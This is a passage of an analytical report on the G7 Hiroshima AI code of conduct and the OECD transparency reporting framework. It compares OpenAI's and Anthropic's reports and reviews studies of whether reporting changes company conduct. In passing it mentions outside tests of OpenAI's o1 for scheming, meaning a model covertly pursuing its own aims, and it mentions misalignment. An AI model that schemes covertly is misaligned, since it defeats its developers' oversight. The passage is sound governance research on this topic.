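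### One action, three kinds of answer

Action 1 of the code, on identifying and reducing risks, is a good test of what a reader can learn from individual reports. The closest match in the OECD's first questionnaire is question 1c, where organizations describe how they test whether a system is ready to leave development. Questions 1a, on classifying risks, and 1f, on outside expertise, cover other parts of the action.

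The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. The last column gives the pattern Japan's ministry found across the first-round reports, nine of which came from Japanese companies.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Common answers, according to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: How do you classify risks? | Scores for dangerous capabilities, and a separate company-wide risk framework | A reference to its Transparency Hub | Levels such as prohibited, high, medium and low, or categories such as privacy |
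| 1c: How do you test fitness to leave development? | Human and automated red-teaming, with examples | A reference to its Transparency Hub | Red-teaming and other adversarial tests, some with AI tools |
| 1d: Do you use incident reports? | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |
| 1f: Do you use outside experts? | Yes, with a reference back to 1c | A reference to its Transparency Hub | Often, but not always |

OpenAI's answers contain facts that an outsider could follow up. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names the American and British AI safety institutes and the research organizations METR and Apollo as outside testers. For o1, METR tested the model's autonomy and ability to do AI research, while Apollo tested for scheming (a model covertly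 pursuing its own aims). OpenAI links to the system cards where it published results.

OpenAI's classification of risks is also fairly clear in outline. A model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks, but OpenAI does not explain in the report what would be sufficient or who decides. In its company-wide framework, OpenAI also weighs reputational risks and the impact on the company. That is reasonable for a business, but action 1 concerns risks to other people.

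OpenAI's report does not show whether testing changes the company's decisions. It gives no example of a test that delayed or stopped a release and does not describe what the 100 red-teamers found. OpenAI promises to publish outside testers' findings only "where possible and relevant". Its answers on risk evaluation cover chemical, biological and cyber risks as well as model autonomy. They do not name self-replication or interference with critical infrastructure, which are both on the code's list, though self-replication may fall under autonomy.

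Some of the text is also less informative than its length suggests. OpenAI answers a question about identifying risks and another about data quality and bias with nearly the same passage, which is about aligning and red-teaming models after their initial training.

Anthropic, by contrast, answered seven of the eight questions on risk evaluation (action 1) only by naming sections of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website, and answered the eighth with "yes". The report itself therefore contains almost no information on action 1 beyond these references. Elsewhere Anthropic sometimes answered directly, writing for example that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, when they join.

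Directing readers to its website saved Anthropic from maintaining a second copy of information it had already published, but it also lets Anthropic change the text without filing a new report. It has evidently done so. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the hub that the April 2025 report relied on for risk evaluation, now refers to the company's compliance with SB 53, a California law that the governor signed in September 2025. Anyone who follows the report's directions today will read a newer text, and will need an archived copy to find out what Anthropic was telling the OECD at the time. The page also covers Anthropic's commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so little of it is specific to the code.

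The ministry notes that a Canadian government toolkit lists action 1 among three actions that are especially difficult for small and medium-sized businesses, along with monitoring after release and technical standards. Still, one micro-enterprise told the OECD in 2026 that it checks each AI tool for its "agentic surface", meaning "which connectors and tools it can reach", and for what the tool could do without a human acting.

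That is a short answer to a narrower question than 1c, but it describes a check that another small firm could copy. The firm does not say in this answer who carries out the check, how often, or whether it has ever rejected a tool as a result. The OECD's article does not name the firm, which makes the rest of the firm's answers harder to find.

Japanese companies, and others that use Japanese guidance, can get help with the wording. For question 1c, the ministry suggests mentioning methods such as stress tests, bias evaluations and tests of unusual inputs, and saying whether staff or outsiders perform them. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) adds a worksheet with example answers for staff to pass between departments. This help should make a company's first report less daunting. It may also make reports more alike, since companies can pick phrases from a list, and readers will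 struggle to tell whether a company that mentions stress tests runs them thoroughly.

OpenAI and Anthropic filed again in 2026, using the revised form. Differences between a company's two reports may therefore reflect the new questions and tick boxes rather than a change in how the company tests its models.

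## What outside studies show about the code's effect

Most outside research on the code is about the OECD's reporting framework, since the reports are the most visible thing organizations have done under the code. Researchers have learned a fair amount about why companies file reports and how useful the reports are to readers, but much less about whether any company builds or tests AI differently because of the code.

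### Interviews with companies that filed

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with staff at 11 of the first 19 organizations to file reports. The three Japanese academics interviewed them by video in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had written their company's report, and they spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity. In June, most interviewees also met in Tokyo with government officials, academics and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

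The eleven companies interviewed were all large. Seven were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The researchers also approached the other eight organizations, including all five of the smaller ones, but had not interviewed any of them by late June. Anthropic had joined as a twelfth company by July, according to Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's slides *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025). Five of the original eleven (Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI) had helped design the questionnaire, so they had some stake in its success.

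The interviewees had different readers in mind. Some wanted to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, and others hoped to gain regulators' trust and influence future rules. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for clients who were choosing a supplier. Others wrote for the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs, and some valued the report mainly as a way to align their own staff. A company could achieve any of these aims without changing how it tests its models.

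The internal benefits are closer to an effect on conduct. Interviewees said that compiling answers to the questionnaire made departments coordinate and reflect on how they governed AI. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published. Others had to gather new information internally and write new documents, so the questionnaire at least led them to record previously unwritten practices.

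*Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (Tokyo College, 2026) describes more specific examples that company representatives gave at a public event in November 2025. Naohiro Furukawa, who had run AI governance alone at the Japanese company ABEJA since 2020, said some of the harder questions made him notice "aspects he had previously overlooked". Rakuten's speaker said the exercise showed that the company could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. NTT's speaker reported more inquiries from institutional investors after the company talked about its work at events.

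Furukawa's remark is probably the best evidence of an effect in this material, because it describes someone learning from the form. The event report does not record what he had overlooked or whether ABEJA fixed it. KDDI's experience suggests little effect. Its coordinator, Koichi Takagi, put the company's name into the questions, had ChatGPT and similar tools draft answers from public sources, and then checked them with colleagues. This was a sensible way to save time, but a report that a chatbot can draft from public sources is unlikely to contain much that outsiders could not already find.

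These were one-minute talks at an event meant to encourage more companies to file. Ema helped organize the event and had personally invited ABEJA to join the framework. Her slides also list an affiliation with Japan's AI Safety Institute. She therefore promotes the framework and is also one of its main researchers, and the interviews are better evidence of what reporting companies value than of how well reporting works.

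At the June meeting, the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly, and others raised similar objections with the OECD. Ema and colleagues eventually advised against general rankings, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a measure tend to improve the measure at the expense of what it was supposed to track. They suggested that external audits might belong in a separate scheme. In their slides, they still wanted government agencies and courts to act against deceptive reports, and journalists, academics and civil society groups to help detect false claims. This would be difficult because most of these outsiders cannot see what happens inside the companies.

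### A review of 24 reports and a survey

The January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues is broader. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, produced it with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The researchers read 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed practitioners, civil society representatives, and some of the framework's designers.

The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. It used a convenience sample of people who answered the team's posts on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. That figure cannot be generalized to the AI industry as a whole, where awareness may well be lower, because people interested in AI governance were more likely to see and answer the survey.

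The main finding is that the framework's flexibility helped attract a wide range of organizations but made their reports hard to compare. The first questionnaire let each organization choose what to describe and in how much detail. Thirteen of the 24 organizations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took mixed or other approaches. The reports are of little help to a customer choosing between two suppliers if one supplier describes a model and the other describes company-wide practices.

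The reports were also hard to verify. Most organizations did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, to show how well it worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which covered whether an organization did something but not how.

Companies with the most resources did not always give the most useful answers. Some leading model developers pointed readers to their own policy documents and system cards, as Anthropic did for most of its answers on risk evaluation. Smaller developers often answered the technical questions in detail but said little about governance, and some used the form partly as advertising. Bogen and colleagues suggest that firms under intense public scrutiny may prefer to control what they disclose. That is plausible, but a developer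 with hundreds of published pages may also just not want to copy them into a form.

The study's recommendations follow from these problems:

- The OECD should tailor its guidance to an organization's size and role, mix structured with open questions, and ask for more quantitative measures.
- Organizations should answer in the form itself, and explain any links they add.
- Reports should disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of them, who did so, when, and what the auditors found.
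- Governments and large customers should consider giving weight to good reports in procurement, partnerships and funding.
- The OECD should admit organizations from all Friends Group countries. At the time, the rules excluded 13 of them, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

Version 2.0 addressed the first of these recommendations best, with its role labels and tick boxes. But the OECD still does not verify answers, and it still does not accept organizations from every Friends Group country. It is also unclear how much the study contributed to the improvements, since the OECD had been collecting complaints from participants since 2025.

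Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, give Brookings unrestricted funding. One of the ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. Bogen and colleagues disclose both facts and state that no donor influenced the findings. Their criticism of large developers gives no obvious reason to doubt this. Still, their recommendations are mild. They ask companies to disclose any past audits but do not ask them to undergo one.

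### Comparing the form with EU law and with company risks

Two later works examine the wording of version 2.0 of the form. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes how the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organization, compared the form in June 2026 with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI models. CeSIA found that 80% of the form's questions concern topics that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

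Multiplying the two figures gives about 46% of the whole form. Ségerie and Salter call the overlap substantial, and it probably is for a company that already complies with EU law, since the company can reuse the same evidence for the form. But more than half of the form has a weak match in the EU rules or none.

The mapping shows how far a company can reuse its paperwork, but not whether the code changes what the company does. The overlap between the code and EU law also makes any such change harder to detect. If a developer tests for severe risks because EU law requires it and then describes those tests to the OECD, the law caused the testing, not the code. The report may still be useful to the public, because anyone can read what a company files with the OECD, while the technical documentation required under EU rules is meant for regulators.

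*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0 as an improvement but identifies a different gap. Version 2.0 has no question about which AI risks an organization is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe an elaborate process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces.

Companies rarely say unprompted which AI risks their safety measures address. Saeri and colleagues coded 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce risk but seldom linked it to a particular risk, and 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in that group, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or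 values.

Saeri and colleagues discuss the OECD framework in one passage of a much broader paper. They assessed the form's questions, not companies' answers, and their sample of listed companies leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the form's tick boxes mention specific risks, so a conscientious company will name several. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders are among the companies studied. The paper states that none of these funders influenced the analysis, and readers can check its criticism against the form itself.

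### Voluntary reporting, audits and mandates

Business groups like the framework largely because it is voluntary and international. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) called it a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. The group, which represents employers at the OECD, stressed that companies share information at their own discretion. It also wanted countries' rules to be compatible so that companies can operate across borders more easily.

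Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, makes a similar case in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026). She argues that the main regulatory obstacle to responsible AI is fragmentation, because countries define risk and transparency differently, and that a common framework would give companies one set of terms for describing what they do. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0 and sells AI agents to businesses in many countries, so it would benefit directly from fewer sets of rules.

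The argument about fragmentation is a good reason for a common form but a weaker reason for making it optional, because governments could require companies to complete the same form. The better, practical argument for voluntary reporting is that the G7 cannot legislate, and if each member wrote its own mandate, they might create the patchwork that Goldman fears. A voluntary scheme can also start quickly and include organizations that are still working out what to disclose.

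But reporting is voluntary and companies can leave, so the OECD has to be careful about asking for anything that would embarrass them. Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail could discourage small firms in particular, and observe that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. Some companies stay out for reasons other than difficulty or unfamiliarity. Meta, for example, helped design the first questionnaire but has never filed a report.

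Saeri and colleagues favour firmer disclosure requirements. They propose that all large companies report on a small core of AI risks, and on others that matter for their sector or their role in AI. A bank, for example, would report on fraud. They also point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard under which an organization lists every control and justifies including or excluding it. Companies would keep sensitive details confidential, since a firm can acknowledge that its AI is vulnerable to attack without explaining how to attack it.

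Disclosure can be a substitute for action. Research on environmental reporting has found companies that disclose strategically instead of changing what they do, and a mandate alone would not prevent this. Audits address the problem more directly because someone outside the company examines the evidence. They also cost money, and *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) presents the absence of "ISO-style audits" as an attraction for small firms. That argument is fair for a ten-person company that uses someone else's model, but much less persuasive for the few companies that build the most capable models and can easily afford an auditor.

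Binding law also gives a regulator the authority to ask follow-up questions. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies have also reported to the OECD, which cannot compel them to answer further questions.

### Laws, tenders and policies that credit the code

Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that soft law can affect behaviour indirectly if laws, contracts or purchasing rules give it weight. The code could have this kind of effect, and Japan has gone furthest in this direction. Ema and colleagues write that Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 makes businesses responsible for transparency and accountability, and that the government plans to align its national guidelines with the Hiroshima framework. But filing a report under the framework does not count as complying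 with the Act, Ema said at the November event, according to Tokyo College. She described reporting as useful preparation for deciding what a company may need to disclose.

There is less evidence of the code's effect on procurement. The handbook lists greater credibility with buyers and investors among the benefits companies described in interviews, but it doesn't name any tender that a report helped to win or any purchasing rule that mentions the reports. Bogen and colleagues present procurement as an incentive that governments and large customers should consider, which suggests it was not yet common in early 2026.

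The evidence from company policies is no clearer. In the handbook, NTT's Muneki Nemoto writes that the group based its AI policies on the laws and guidelines of the main countries where it operates and on international frameworks. He also says that NTT's role in the Hiroshima process brought its global operations closer together, but he does not identify a rule that NTT adopted because of the code.

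### Whether anyone behaves differently

The code would affect conduct if it led an organization to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as commission an outside test, delay a release because of the result, or restrict access to its model weights. Publishing an old policy in a new format affects only disclosure, which has some value but does not make a model safer.

The code's effect is hard to isolate because leading American companies had already promised the White House much of what is in the code. Since then, developers have also had to consider the Seoul commitments, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. If OpenAI shares a model with outside testers before release, the reason could be any of these, its own judgement or pressure from customers.

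A simple comparison between organizations that file reports and those that do not would also be misleading. Ema and colleagues divide the development of AI governance into seven phases and advise organizations preparing a report to assume that they have already reached the fourth or fifth. Companies that follow this advice will have better governance than average before they file, so finding that they also have it afterwards would be weak evidence that filing improved it.

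Bogen and colleagues' survey asked people whose organizations had filed whether completing the form had helped prompt changes in internal policy, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the choices. They do not publish the tally. The number of responses was probably small, since only 24 organizations had filed, and the answers would have reflected the respondents' own view of what caused the changes. They recommend that companies explain how their governance has changed over time and whether reporting played a part, which the OECD could ask about by adding one question to the form.

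None of these studies compares companies' conduct before and after the code, or compares organizations that file reports with similar ones that do not. Bogen and colleagues surveyed people from both groups, but asked about their opinions of the framework.

Research on climate reporting has used a stronger design. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study of British companies after the United Kingdom required listed firms to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in annual reports. Those firms cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison matters because energy prices, for instance, could have lowered emissions everywhere. But the result does not show that a voluntary questionnaire would have a similar effect. The UK reporting was legally required, and emissions can be measured in tonnes, while the quality of red-teaming has no comparable unit.

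Researchers could still do better with public records. Saeri and colleagues have published data on what 200 companies disclosed up to early 2026. Their sample includes Alphabet, Amazon and Salesforce, which take part in the reporting framework, and Meta, which does not. Researchers could repeat the exercise in a few years to see whether disclosure had improved faster among participants. The most practical way to test conduct may be to look at the transparency reports under action 3. Release dates and system cards are public, so a researcher could check how often and how promptly each developer published a card for a new model before and after it joined the framework. The answer would still be uncertain, because there are few leading developers and even fewer have stayed out.
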